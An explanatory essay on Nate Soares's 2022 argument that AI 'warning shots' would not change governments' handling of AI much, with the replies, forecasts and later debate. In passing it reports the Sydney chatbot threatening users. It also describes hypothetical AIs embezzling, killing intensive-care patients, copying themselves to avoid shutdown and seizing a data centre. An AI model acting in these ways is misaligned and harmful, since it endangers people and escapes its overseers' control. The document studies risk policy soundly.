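# Nate Soares's "Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change the Picture Much" and the Responses to It

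## The 2022 post and the thinking behind it

Nate Soares is an AI safety researcher who in 2022 ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. For most of MIRI's history, its staff have worked on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Soares and Yudkowsky both think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, will probably kill everyone if developers build it before solving alignment.

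On 6 October 2022 Soares, who posts as So8res, published *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (So8res, 2022) on the discussion forum LessWrong. The post argues against a hope shared by many people who worry about AI. They think governments do little now because the danger is abstract. They expect that an AI system will at some point do something frightening and expensive, short of ending the world, and that governments will then act together to prevent anything worse. The post argues that COVID-19 had already tested whether governments respond this way, and that the result was bad. It takes about three minutes to read and rests on that one case.

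### What counts as a warning shot

Soares never defines "warning shot", and people in the debate use the term for quite different events. Rob Bensinger, his colleague at MIRI, means any event in which people perceive AI to have caused a very large amount of destruction. The event need not reveal anything about the AI's goals, and on this wording the perception could even be mistaken. Someone arguing with Bensinger used a much stricter definition, under which the AI must clearly show deceptive and hostile intent and must either do some damage or be capable enough that anyone can see how a stronger version would. Bensinger replied that such an event would surprise him more, since more things have to be true at once, and that he would expect it only very shortly before AGI destroyed or saved the world. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on an effective altruism forum, uses a definition somewhere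 between these two, a public display of misalignment that stops short of existential catastrophe.

Other writers define the term by what people do afterwards. Kokotajlo (2020), in *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, made it depend on the event's effect on a substantial fraction of the people who matter, such as governments and AI researchers. One commenter replied that requiring half of the current sceptics to change their minds was a demanding standard, which COVID-19 would probably not meet for pandemics. The commenter thought it plausible that AI warning shots would do little better than pandemic ones, which is close to what Soares argued two years later. But the commenter also expected many smaller failures that look like malice, such as AI employees embezzling money and AI assistants threatening their users, and thought these would convince most people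 that there was a serious problem.

The wiki of the EA Forum, the effective altruists' main discussion site, defines "warning shot" most strictly, as a global catastrophe that indirectly lowers existential risk by raising concern about later catastrophes. It uses "warning sign" for anything that merely raises concern, such as a persuasive book.

If a warning shot is by definition an event that changes minds or lowers risk, then Soares's title is close to a contradiction. His claim has content only if the term means an event short of irreversible catastrophe that shows, or seems to show, that AI is dangerous, however people react to it.

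### The fire alarm and the law of continued failure

Some of the thinking behind the post goes back to a 2017 essay by Yudkowsky about why people keep putting off work on AGI. He begins with a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley had students complete a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Of eight groups of three students, five neither reacted nor reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who feigned indifference. Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky, so each person keeps a calm face and glances at the others, who are doing the same.

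A fire alarm breaks this deadlock even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. (Yudkowsky could not remember ever leaving a building for an alarm and finding a real fire.) The alarm creates common knowledge. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody loses face by walking out.

Yudkowsky predicted that AGI would have no such alarm. He thought every sign of its approach would remain open to dispute, because people can always conclude that the task was easier than it looked. When the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, for example, researchers mostly learned that a machine can play chess without general techniques. He also describes questioning a panel of eminent AI researchers, most of whom had just agreed that AGI was far off. He asked them to name the least impressive feat they were very confident nobody could achieve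 within two years. After a silence, they gave two tentative answers. He took this to mean that their confidence did not come from any worked-out model of progress.

The fire-alarm argument concerns signs that AGI is near. A disaster is a different kind of event because it leaves victims and angry voters, and a big enough one, unlike smoke, might make it socially safe to act. So the argument is not enough by itself to support Soares's conclusion. At the end of his post, he links to the rule he took from the essay, which Yudkowsky calls the law of continued failure.

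Yudkowsky states the law through an example. If a country is careless enough to protect everyone's bank accounts and credit applications with a nine-digit number kept in plain text, it is not competent enough to correct course after a leak exposes a hundred million of the numbers. A country able to react well to the leak would not have set things up that way. More generally, an institution that fails massively and obviously will not start behaving intelligently the next time it is prodded. Yudkowsky allows an exception for institutions that already do nearly everything right and go wrong at only one or two steps.

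His supporting evidence is thin. He offers an anecdote about donors in MIRI's early days, reporting that people who planned to donate "next year" were quite often still planning to donate "next year" a year later. He doesn't count how governments have behaved after disasters, so the law is best read as a rule of thumb about where to put the burden of proof.

### Would a disaster shut down the labs?

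Earlier in 2022, a LessWrong user called lc argued nearly the opposite of what Soares would say. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed if a lab causes a major disaster* responded to the writer David Chapman, who had remarked that officialdom would ignore an AI disaster just as it now ignores pandemics, even though COVID killed millions of people. The same reasoning would be the core of Soares's argument.

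lc preferred a different precedent. American anti-nuclear activists had warned for years about meltdowns, and nuclear scientists had told them that a meltdown was impossible. Then in 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody could conclusively trace a single death to the accident, and yet, on lc's telling, the activists won regulation so heavy that building new plants in the United States stopped making economic sense. The difference from COVID lies in whom people can blame. When a disease kills people there are "only boring institutional failures", whereas a meltdown comes with a company and an industry attached. If the press could pin millions of deaths on a big technology firm's AI lab, lc expected something near a shutdown of AI research. The model for the government's response would be the one to 9/11, with a new security department, much larger intelligence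 budgets and "a war in the wrong country". American gain-of-function laboratories, which alter pathogens to make them more transmissible or more harmful in order to study them, had escaped this treatment because COVID did not come from them.

Commenters found weaknesses in the post's argument. One pointed out that COVID may well have come from a laboratory, but that the story is too complicated for anyone to be obviously to blame, and that the same could be true of an AI disaster. The same commenter noted that regulation had held back civilian nuclear power while military programmes continued. The AI equivalent would be a ban on selling graphics chips to the public while the labs kept racing. The claim lc makes is also narrower than the title suggests. "We might still fail," lc writes, and doubts that a misaligned AI able to cause a disaster on that scale would leave anyone alive to respond.

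Bensinger replied in a comment on lc's post, repeating something he had written on Facebook a few months before. He thought a warning shot was possible but unlikely to come in time, and that it could easily make matters worse. In his view, handling AI well means getting many separate things right, including which work to restrict, whom to trust with the rest, and what research to fund. A shock changes only how afraid people are. It does not improve their understanding of the problem, and whatever they do in the first panic may become rules and habits that nobody can later undo.

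Some of the harms he listed are specific. The places most likely to regulate strictly may also have the most careful researchers, so regulation could slow them down and let reckless ones catch up. Bensinger thought DeepMind was in the lead at the time and unusually willing to consider the risk, so whoever replaced it would probably be worse. Governments might ban private work and build AGI themselves. Machine-learning researchers might come to resent the whole subject of safety. A spectacular accident would also demonstrate AI's power, which could persuade people to invest far more in it.

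He also made a more abstract argument. If ten settings must all be right, and a random upheaval has a one-in-ten chance of fixing any one of them, the chance that it fixes all ten is one in ten billion. A lucky upheaval might fix one or two, but people would still have to set the rest deliberately. Someone objected that a warning shot provides specific, useful information, unlike a random upheaval. Bensinger agreed that it is not random and said only that large effects may run in unexpected directions. This concession considerably weakens the abstract argument, since an event that teaches people something true could improve several settings together. It does not affect the worries about slowing careful actors and attracting investment.

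Bensinger could imagine an accident with a narrow AI system serving as a helpful warning shot if it happened 20 to 40 years before AGI. Serious technical people could then discuss frightening outcomes without embarrassment, and progress might slow by about five years. However, he suspected that AGI was less than 20 years away.

### How gain-of-function research became the test case

The comparison between AI and virology predates Soares's post. Earlier in 2022, Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who had left MIRI for academia, suggested that AI companies could show alarming capabilities to influential outsiders, who would then help to bring in regulation. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that the world had plenty of ideas for regulating gain-of-function research, and plenty of scary demonstrations, but had still not banned it. He asked how a demonstration would get the world's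 governments to jointly prevent dangerous AI. He called gain-of-function research a much easier case than AI, because people know what a plague looks like and there is no giant economic incentive to do the research.

In the same discussion, another participant raised an idea then circulating loosely in these circles, which was to campaign for a gain-of-function ban as practice for a ban on dangerous AI. Campaigners would learn what works, or at least what obstacles they would face, and would make their mistakes where they would do less harm. A clumsy attempt to regulate AI might turn it into a partisan issue and make the industry wary. The participant vaguely remembered that leading biosecurity people saw easier ways to make progress. A commenter in another LessWrong thread put the proposal more harshly, suggesting that people try the ban first and either gain experience or "allow foolish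 optimists to have their dangerous optimism broken".

### The argument of October 2022

Soares had been giving similar advice since early 2021. He told effective altruists, the movement to which much of the post is addressed, to do everything they could to make government sane about biological risk while the pandemic was fresh, because this was a practice run for AI. The post is his verdict on the practice run. Laid out in steps, with one premise that Soares leaves unstated, the argument goes like this:

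1. COVID-19 was a warning shot about biological risk. It cost trillions of dollars and, by Soares's reckoning, tens of millions of lives.
2. People tried to use it to get better policy, and they achieved approximately nothing.
3. Banning gain-of-function research is far easier than coordinating on AI.
4. Institutions that fail at the easier task after a warning shot will also fail at the harder one after a warning shot. (This is the unstated premise.)
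5. So an AI warning shot will not bring about the coordination on AI that the world needs.

Soares's fullest argument is that gain-of-function research should be easier to restrict than AI. Governments often fund the biology laboratories, so no industry's profits depend on the work. He describes the forces behind it as "half-a-dozen researchers thinking it's cool and might be helpful". In AI, whoever ignores safety and rushes ahead stands to make enormous sums, and the argument for expecting a catastrophe is murkier and more abstract than the argument for fearing a plague. The United States had suspended federal funding for some gain-of-function work during the 2010s, but lifted the suspension after three years.

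Soares uses the ban as an example, saying that people who know biosecurity might name better targets and that his complaint covers those too. As of October 2022, he saw no prospect of a global ban and no equivalent achievement, while the government kept funding research he considered harmful and put no serious money into what might help, such as vaccine infrastructure. He gives less support for his claim that people had tried hard. He refers to "valiant effort" but names no campaign, so a reader cannot tell whether governments resisted strong pressure or faced little.

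lc's distinction between natural and man-made disasters bears on the opening premise, and Soares does not deal with it. COVID taught people to fear a disease. To get from there to a ban on laboratory work they also had to believe that the virus had escaped from a laboratory, or to reason that if an ordinary pandemic is this bad then nobody should be engineering worse ones. A disaster that people could plainly trace to an AI system would need no such extra step. That leaves COVID a weaker test than Soares makes it, though his point about money pulls the other way.

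The argument depends most on its unstated premise that governments are more or less competent in general, so that failure at an easy task predicts failure at a hard one. The law of continued failure would support it if the law were well established. Most of the critics who replied to Soares that October disputed this premise.

### The two replies he considers

Soares reports two reasons people had given him for staying hopeful. The first is that the government action needed to make AI go well may be neither large nor precise. He admits that he does not really understand this view, but he guesses that its holders may think AI will go well by default, so long as the government does not use antitrust law to break up a company that is about to solve alignment. Or they may think that all that matters is preventing an authoritarian regime from getting there first, and that governments are good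 at working against such regimes. He doubts that he could pass an "ideological Turing test" by stating the view well enough to be mistaken for someone who holds it. This leaves the objection unanswered, since someone who thinks modest measures would be enough has no reason to give up hope because an ambitious one failed.

The other reason is that effective altruists had worked on pandemic policy for only a few years and were young and little known among the many voices advising governments. On this view, if another pandemic came in 20 years, their people would hold senior posts and more would get done, and the same would go for AI. The failure after COVID would then be evidence about inexperienced advisers, and only weak evidence about governments. Soares has "some sympathy" for this argument but doubts that sane advisers have much real impact. He wishes he could test whether they do as decisively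 as he thinks COVID tested the idea that governments in their present form respond well to warning shots.

He grants that one could defensibly hold that AI safety never needed government help. But he puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks that it does need such help and that governments will provide it after a warning shot. They have to explain why the voices of reason should be so much louder and more effective in 2041 than they were in 2021. He expects people to be as suspicious of that explanation as they rightly are of anyone who is sure that their own political party will soon become popular, take power and carry out the policies they like.

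### What "probably" and "much" leave open

Soares argues that governments probably wouldn't respond adequately to a warning shot, though he attaches no number to "probably". He sets a very high bar for an adequate response because he thinks the problem is very hard. He does not predict that AI will produce no warning shots or that governments would ignore one, and hearings, new agencies and burdensome rules are all compatible with the post. He writes only about governments and does not address whether a warning shot would change the conduct of AI companies or researchers, a question his critics took up at once.

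A comment defending Soares on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* argues that people should give more weight to whether a plan still works when governments behave badly. The commenter reasons that AGI would require some government to perform better than any government ever has, and that the pandemic was probably the best chance anyone would get to find out whether outside advisers could bring that about. The commenter adds that COVID does not prove governments never do anything right, and that people should keep trying to improve them, since marginal gains might help and unprecedented things do sometimes happen.

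On this reading, Soares and lc disagree less than their titles suggest. An AI disaster might lead to one company closing and heavy paperwork for the others, while the race to AGI continued in the same country or elsewhere. lc could then fairly say that the disaster had curtailed AI research, even though the picture had not changed much in Soares's sense.

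## The replies of October 2022

The disagreement in the replies to Soares was over how much anyone could infer about AI from governments' handling of COVID. Hardly anyone who replied claimed that governments had handled it well.

### Did officials think they had received a warning?

Fabian Schimpf, commenting on Soares's LessWrong post, thought governments had behaved consistently. Their official position was that COVID had passed to humans from animals, so it gave them no reason to ban laboratory work. Roko expected "significant action" if someone found strong technical evidence of a laboratory origin, and suggested paying dozens of qualified people to look for it for up to a decade. Dmitry Zelensky later replied that the missing data are in China, which will not release them soon, and that most people would judge the finding by their politics anyway.

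Bensinger replied to Schimpf that governments had also neglected vaccine technology, which protects against natural viruses as well as engineered ones, so believing in a natural origin does not excuse them. He also argued that officials who can't imagine that a virus leaked, when it may have, are even less likely to imagine a misaligned superintelligence, an AI much more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, because any AI system that misbehaves early enough for the warning to be useful will be very different from one. Schimpf had mentioned that smallpox and Ebola failed to serve as warnings too, and Bensinger thought this made things worse: "We're already playing in Easy Mode here."

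Schimpf replied that a government that doesn't recognize a problem will handle it badly, however easy or hard it is. He agreed that warning shots would not do much good at present. He still hoped that governments mainly have trouble seeing problems, and can act on the ones they see. If so, it would help to study how people came to interpret past shocks, and to prepare for the arguments that would follow an AI incident.

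habryka (Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong) expected people to explain AI incidents away, for example by deciding that "this company's CEO was evil" and that nothing was wrong with AI systems in general. This is awkward for lc, who had argued that a disaster produces regulation when there is a company to blame. A villain makes it easier to punish somebody, but also easier to stop there.

### Was the response nil, and how hard had anyone tried?

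In his point about vaccines, Bensinger assumes that governments failed to pay for protection, and the American record can be checked. Biden wanted $30 billion for pandemic preparedness in Build Back Better, his 2021 spending package. By August, Democrats in Congress were considering cutting $25 billion of it, according to Common Dreams' *'Stunning': Democrats Considering Major Cuts to Future Pandemic Preparedness* (2021). Gabriel Bankman-Fried of the lobbying group Guarding Against Pandemics said it "defies belief" that anyone had to fight for the money after COVID.

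The whole package was shrinking at the time. *Public Health Infrastructure and Pandemic Preparedness Provisions* (2021), by the health policy organisation KFF, put the first House version at $3.5 trillion, including $51.8 billion for public health infrastructure and preparedness together. By November the House was considering a version half that size. Funding for pandemic prevention fell to about $2.7 billion, roughly half of it to modernise government laboratories. The package eventually became the Inflation Reduction Act, which did not include the $30 billion.

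A commenter on the EA Forum copy of Soares's post passed on two explanations from people close to the negotiations. A former senior Biden official said the administration couldn't fight effectively for pandemic preparedness money because constituents weren't demanding it from their representatives. Bankman-Fried had told a conference that Democratic leaders asked members of Congress for their top three issues, to learn what they could safely cut, and that few or none named pandemic preparedness. The commenter concluded that the lobby had enough friends in the administration to get the money onto the agenda but too little power to keep it there. The American Prospect, reporting before the bill was final, had suggested that if full funding came, it might be because of the group's "inside lobbying".

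Some people did try, at least on funding, and by these accounts they failed because voters did not care enough. This partly supports Soares, since the worst pandemic in a century had not made preparedness a top-three issue for politicians. But it also suggests that one thing missing was public demand, which a different kind of disaster might create.

Soares's summary of the results as "approximately nothing" is harsh about the spending. One EA Forum commenter did a quick search and found smaller sums, of around $0.5 billion and $2 billion, approved or still under discussion. The administration had also kept requesting money. *The Biden Administration's Historic Investment in Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense* (2022), from the White House, set out a request for $88.2 billion over five years. However, Congress had to approve that money, and another commenter still regretted that the United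 States had not managed to pass a preparedness bill.

A British commenter described an experience "radically different" from Soares's. The commenter had published a paper advising the government on managing risks, and had noticed almost nobody else turning to policy in 2020. The work went much better than expected, and the government seemed willing to learn and to commit to doing better. The commenter wondered whether the difference came from luck, a more receptive country, better advocacy, or a smaller American effort than Soares implied. A government's commitment to improve is weaker evidence than actual improvement, but the British case still counts against the idea that officials will not listen.

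There is the least evidence of effort on gain-of-function research, which was Soares's main example. On LessWrong, a commenter called mic knew of no effective altruist project aimed at banning it, and suspected that the movement had spent more hours on recruiting and community building in the previous two years. Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, had noticed that far more people at effective altruism conferences were interested in AI policy than in biological risk, and that even the biosecurity people were mostly working on something else. The movement's donations follow the same pattern. Someone who checked the grants of its Long-Term Future Fund in December 2020 found five for pandemics, totaling $114,000, while AI had received about 19 times as much. Open Philanthropy, the movement's biggest funder, was an exception and had given large amounts before COVID.

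Two years is also a short time to judge a policy campaign. An EA Forum commenter with experience of such work wrote that activists normally allow six to ten years for a significant reform and expect many failures on the way. Their example was the law letting Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, negotiate drug prices, which followed an eight-year, $100 million campaign by one philanthropic organisation. *Has anyone done research on why Covid-19 didn't become a bigger warning shot* (Peter, 2025) raised the question again, and the biosecurity researcher David Manheim blamed global health security organisations. He said they had concentrated on stopping the spread and waited until around mid-2021 to look beyond COVID, largely because they lacked the capacity to do both.

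Vaniver, another LessWrong commenter, pointed out that a lack of effort was not obviously good news. Vaniver thought a gain-of-function ban looked like a "slam dunk", and that if such policies weren't worth attempting, policy probably couldn't deliver the much harder things AI requires. A 2021 Senate bill had already proposed making the earlier funding moratorium permanent and cutting off federal money to any institution doing the research, but it stalled.

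Zelensky thought a ban would be a mistake rather than a success, and he took the absence of a panicked ban as a sign that governments work. Anyone who agrees with him will learn little about warning shots from Soares's main example, though the loss of preparedness money is harder to describe as good judgement.

### Does failure at an easy task predict failure at a harder one?

Kokotajlo wrote the highest-voted reply to Soares's post, and it addressed Soares's unstated premise. A government is "big and diverse and crazy," he wrote, so it can be competent at one thing and incompetent at another, even if the thing it does well is objectively harder. COVID is only one example and so not overwhelming evidence, which would leave some hope, "10%?", that governments can behave sanely about AGI. He called this the only viable counterargument he had heard. He said examples would make it more convincing,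 and asked for the three best cases of governments responding competently to something that resembles AGI risk.

Commenters offered quite a few:

- the repair of the Y2K bug, which people feared would crash computers when the year 2000 arrived
- the bans on biological and chemical weapons
- the phase-out of CFCs, the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer
- the slow spread of nuclear weapons
- the American response to 9/11
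- the Nunn–Lugar programme, under which the United States helped former Soviet states to secure and dismantle weapons
- the tracking of dangerous asteroids

Some of these required no disaster beforehand. The EA Forum commenter who listed several of them thought success depends on conditions such as whether the danger threatens decision-makers personally, whether the harm is sudden, whether a response already exists and whether there is a good political story.

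Kaj Sotala recalled that Anders Sandberg, an Oxford researcher, had once studied bans and concluded that "things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants to have them". Chemical weapons were not very effective in modern warfare, CFCs had good substitutes, and human cloning had few customers. By this rule, AI should be extremely hard to ban. But low demand can't be enough for a ban, because governments haven't banned gain-of-function research, which on Soares's account only a handful of researchers want. The story of the $30 billion suggests that somebody may also have to want the ban.

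Nuclear non-proliferation is the best candidate for a hard task that governments managed. A commenter, Mau, argued that without intervention, states would have had much stronger reasons to get nuclear weapons than anyone has to do gain-of-function research, yet proliferation has been very slow. Chan agreed, but thought special circumstances explained it. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop the spread, and they could force smaller states to comply because those states relied on one or the other for protection. Chan expected AI to be harder than any problem countries had solved together, because it is useful and very profitable. Mau replied that the nuclear case still proves Kokotajlo's point, because governments managed the harder task but not the easier one. Mau also guessed that an obvious AI warning shot would give the United States and China the kind of shared interest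 that the superpowers once had.

On the EA Forum, someone defending Soares quoted Yudkowsky on the limits of comparing AI to nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky accepts that a narrow chip supply chain might make AI easier to control, much as it helped that not every country can mine uranium. But nuclear bombs did not "produce streams of gold" and then set the atmosphere on fire when someone turned the stream up past an unpredictable point. He would be more cheerful about a few great powers controlling AGI if more powerful AGI did not bring more wealth, and if better software could not keep reducing the hardware AGI needs.

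Vaniver and Mau then argued about how much COVID proves. Vaniver granted that failing at something that seems easy does not logically rule out success at something harder, but said it is surely evidence against success. Mau agreed that it was "some evidence" but thought it fell well short of showing that policy probably can't deliver.

The failure after COVID is stronger evidence about how governments would handle AI if their competence is general than if it varies by issue. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that someone initially gave governments a 20% chance of being able to handle AI, and thought that governments unable to handle it would fail on gain-of-function research 95% of the time. If competence is general, so that capable governments would fail this easier test only 10% of the time, the failure should cut the 20% to under 3%. If competence varies a lot by issue, and capable governments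 would fail the easier test 70% of the time, the 20% should fall only to about 16%. Soares's argument requires something like the first scenario. The comparison cases favour the second, though none of them shows that the starting figure should be high.

### Reasons to expect AI to go differently

Chan broadly agreed with Soares but gave four reasons for more hope, including the greater effort going into AI policy. Another was that governments may already be inclined to do some of the useful things, such as spending heavily on computing power, sanctioning China or breaking up large technology companies. Asking for something with a standard template could be easier than persuading an agency to stop giving a researcher $600,000 when it has made such grants for years. Mau added an example of action that needs only a few governments. Because the chip supply chain has chokepoints in a few countries,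 those countries could shape what everyone does with AI, at least for a time. Mau's example partly explains the view that Soares had said he didn't understand.

However, governments may be inclined to do the wrong things. ChristianKl objected that breaking up technology companies would intensify the AI race, since a single merged company would worry less about being overtaken and could spend more on safety. Chan had met AI policy people on both sides of that question.

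Chan also thought the United States took AI more seriously than COVID as a national security issue. The commenter quanticle doubted that this would help. He or she argued that American officials mostly meant things like biased datasets when they talked about AI safety, and that some seemed willing to risk a catastrophe to stay ahead of China.

jacob_cannell's objection was historical. H. G. Wells imagined atomic weapons in a novel. The physicist Leo Szilard later realised that they were feasible and recruited Albert Einstein to help persuade governments. The governments listened, and they built the bomb as fast as they could. On this view it may even be fortunate that most eminent AI experts were not yet alarmed, because the predictable response to their alarm would be a faster race. The parallel is imperfect, since the letter Einstein signed in 1939 warned of a German bomb and asked for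 support for research, not a ban. Even so, a government can be perfectly competent and still make things worse, and neither Soares's argument nor Kokotajlo's allows for that.

Chan's remaining reason was that effective altruists would get better at influencing governments, as California's pro-housing campaigners had done over ten years. Chan called this a personal crux and said that if the movement's efforts in 2022 were as good as they would ever be, this way of influencing AI was "basically unviable". An EA Forum commenter had listed Sam Bankman-Fried's emergence as a major political donor among the signs of growing influence. Sam was Gabriel's brother and the funder of Guarding Against Pandemics. The movement suffered a setback in November 2022, when his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt.

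Jackson Wagner concluded instead that if existing institutions are this bad, people should be testing new ones, such as self-governing charter cities or governments that choose policies using prediction markets. Wagner admitted that this was a long-term project and that AI might not leave enough time for it.

Another EA Forum commenter asked Soares whether he would think better of warning shots if governments restricted gain-of-function research within the next year. This would have tested how much of his pessimism came from COVID. The commenter defending him suggested that little of it did, calling the claim about governments "overdetermined" and the pandemic useful but hardly necessary evidence for it. If so, disputing the lessons of COVID was unlikely to change the minds of people at MIRI, who mostly rely on their belief that the AI problem is extraordinarily hard.

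### Are governments the right audience?

Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, both alignment researchers, thought Soares had focused on the wrong audience for warning shots. Hubinger was unsure whether warning shots would happen at all, but his main hope for them had always been that they would change the behavior of AI labs already sensitive to the risk, such as OpenAI and DeepMind. Shah expected a warning shot to make it clear that the risk is real, which would lead more people to work on alignment and make AGI companies more willing to adopt specific techniques. He did not think this would replace a technical solution.

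The EA Forum commenter defending Soares replied that Soares, too, placed more hope in corporations than in governments. According to the commenter, Soares did not consider companies perfectly rational, but he thought the best of them were much closer to clearing his high bar than the best governments were. On this account, Soares agreed with Hubinger about which audience was more promising. But Soares could trust companies more than governments without expecting a warning shot to improve them, and the commenter did not say whether he expected that.

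Companies have an advantage because their researchers can examine the system that failed, so they should find it harder to accept an explanation that just blames a wicked chief executive. But a company that slows down alone may fall behind its competitors. One EA Forum commenter had set up a prediction market on whether some prominent event would lead mainstream AI capabilities researchers, the people who make AI systems more powerful, to take the risk more seriously by 2028. It stood at 7%. That figure covers both the event and the reaction, so it could be low because traders expected no such event or because they expected researchers to dismiss it.

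### Two forecasts

In replies to So8res's post, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland each put rough numbers on the whole chain of events. Both stressed that they had written quickly. Larsen asked Lifland to forecast before reading Larsen's numbers.

Larsen agreed with Soares about governments, but considered the machine-learning community more important and easier to influence. He expected that after a warning shot, most capabilities researchers would think about how their own models could fail, and OpenAI would shift most of its resources to alignment. Lifland thought that to make use of a warning shot, the alignment community would need a good plan ready and enough influence to get others to carry it out.

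| Step | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| A warning shot happens | under 10% | 75% |
| People respond in the right way | 80% | 17.5% (50% for a good plan × 35% for enough influence) |
| The response is enough | 70% | 5% |
| All steps together | under 5.6% | 0.66% |
| The last two steps, given a warning shot | 56% | about 0.9% |

Lifland thought a warning shot far more likely than Larsen did, partly because he set a lower bar. An event that scared people about AI might be enough, even if it misrepresented what the alignment community fears. But given a warning shot, Larsen's combined figure for the two later steps is 64 times Lifland's. The response step accounts for a factor of between four and five, and the final step for a factor of 14.

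Much of that 14 arises because Lifland and Larsen were estimating different things. Lifland asked how often warning shots would save a world that was otherwise heading for disaster. Larsen asked how often people would reallocate resources after a warning shot and the result would be enough to produce aligned AGI in time. If alignment is easy, the world might have been fine without any warning, which raises Larsen's figure but not Lifland's. Larsen said that his 70% depended mainly on how hard alignment is, and that he held it very loosely. Only Lifland's figure estimates the difference a warning shot would make. Soares's title is about right on Lifland's figures, although Lifland considered 0.66% "pretty high" for anything that affects AI risk and was planning to help with the preparations.

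habryka challenged Larsen on both his evidence and his confidence. Larsen had written that OpenAI employed about 100 capabilities researchers and 30 alignment researchers. habryka did not know of 30 people there who were working on "making AI not kill everyone" and thought it "kind of crazy" to claim there were. If habryka was right, OpenAI had more room to change than Larsen supposed, but had also given less sign of wanting to. habryka offered to bet against the 80%, while noting the usual difficulty with bets about the end of the world, which is that one side may not be around to collect.

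## How both sides revised the argument, 2023 to mid-2026

In October 2022 the argument was mostly about governments. Over the next few years the sceptics focused more on the event itself, and asked whether people would recognise it as a warning.

### Recognising a warning

The debate's first real example was Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft built into its search engine Bing in early 2023, which threatened some of its users. In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* (2024), the essayist Gwern used the case to argue that a warning shot is a conclusion, not an observation. One person sees Sydney's threats as a sign of danger, while another sees a minor bug that engineers can easily patch and thinks anyone alarmed by it is treating software as a person.

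Gwern expects weak systems' attempts at harm to look like this. A chatbot that can't carry out its threats is funny, like a small child coldly threatening to kill you. People can laugh at the child because nearly all children grow into decent adults, but nobody has that assurance about AI. Users got used to Sydney, made memes and songs about it, and could treat the lack of any disaster as proof that the worriers were wrong. Some people reason the same way about the Cold War's nuclear near misses. Investigators of industrial accidents often find that staff had discounted a string of earlier warnings because nothing bad followed. So a person who promises to worry about AI after a warning shot hasn't committed to being convinced by any particular event, because they will count an event as a warning shot only if it convinces them.

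Gwern makes a good argument against relying on near misses. It supports Soares less, because Gwern assumes that nothing bad happens in a warning shot, whereas Soares's example was a pandemic that killed millions of people.

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, made a related argument about real disasters. Many allies had told her they just had to hope for warning shots, as if a disaster would rescue them. She finds this hope callous and mistaken. Suppose an AI system that runs intensive-care machines decides that its patients would be better off dead, and kills several thousand. The news would arrive one hospital at a time. One hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty update, while a victim's family suspected murder. By the time investigators found the cause, much of the public would have lost interest, and some of the rest would be arguing about end-of-life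 care.

Elmore's example of a warning that worked is her own reaction to ChatGPT. She already had firm views about what it would mean if a machine learned to hold a conversation without anyone programming in the rules of language, so when she saw one do it, she concluded at once that AI would surpass human level in her lifetime. She left her job and was running PauseAI US within months. She therefore wants campaigners to teach people a general picture of the danger, because nobody can predict which accident will come. She accepts that shocks can break through denial and show worried people that others share their worry, but she thinks the benefit will be proportional to the persuasion done beforehand.

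Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, an AI safety researcher, said a sufficient warning would have to leave more than half of policymakers wanting to stop AI development. One researcher told him it would take an AI system taking control of a data centre to change their mind, which Segerie thought would probably be too late. Humanity could pass a point of no return well before anyone died, and a useful warning has to come before that point.

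One reply to Segerie suggested a way around Gwern's problem. Campaigners could describe a demonstration to politicians or military leaders before running it, and get them to agree that "something needed to be done" if it succeeded. That way, the officials would decide what the event meant before they saw it.

### How far would a disaster move the sceptics?

Segerie also reported that people sceptical of AI risk would raise their estimate of catastrophe only from 0.10% to 0.25%, even after a series of escalating AI disasters, but the study he cited gives a different figure.

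*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and the other two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by other effective altruists. Both groups spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

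Each participant estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse with no recovery. They then gave the same estimate on the assumption that some particular event had happened by 2030. The median answers were:

| Assumed event | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| None (estimate at the start) | 0.10% | 25% |
| One disaster, ten-minute forecast | 0.25% | 32% |
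| Escalating disasters, ten-minute forecast | 0.32% | 37% |
| Escalating disasters, one-hour forecast | 1.3% | 17% |

Segerie's 0.25% refers to the single disaster, in which an AI system causes more than 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days. The escalating version involves two events. The first kills at least 10,000 people or does $1 billion of damage, and the second, within three years, kills at least 100,000 or does $10 billion of damage. After the sceptics spent about an hour on that question, their median estimate was 13 times higher than at the start. It was still low, but the sceptics did take disasters into account. They considered this one very unlikely, and Rosenberg and colleagues explain that it would have shown them to be wrong about both how dangerous AI is and how well people control it.

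The concerned group's answers went up in the quick version and down in the slow one, although the question was nearly identical. With 11 people in a group, a median can easily shift like this, so none of these numbers is strong evidence. The fall to 17% would make sense if the group expected a disaster to provoke a useful response. Some of its members gave that reason when answering a related question about whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown.

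All these figures measure belief about risk, while Soares's claim was about policy. A sceptic whose estimate barely moves may think the disaster proves little, or may expect governments to respond well to it. A sceptic with a low estimate may also still favour action. One wrote that governments should respond to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying exactly as they would to a 25% chance.

The study's participants also answered a question closer to Soares's subject, estimating the chance that enforced international agreements would pause AI development for at least six months by 2030. The median estimates were close, at 3% among sceptics and 5% among concerned participants, even though the two groups' initial estimates of the danger had differed by a factor of 250.

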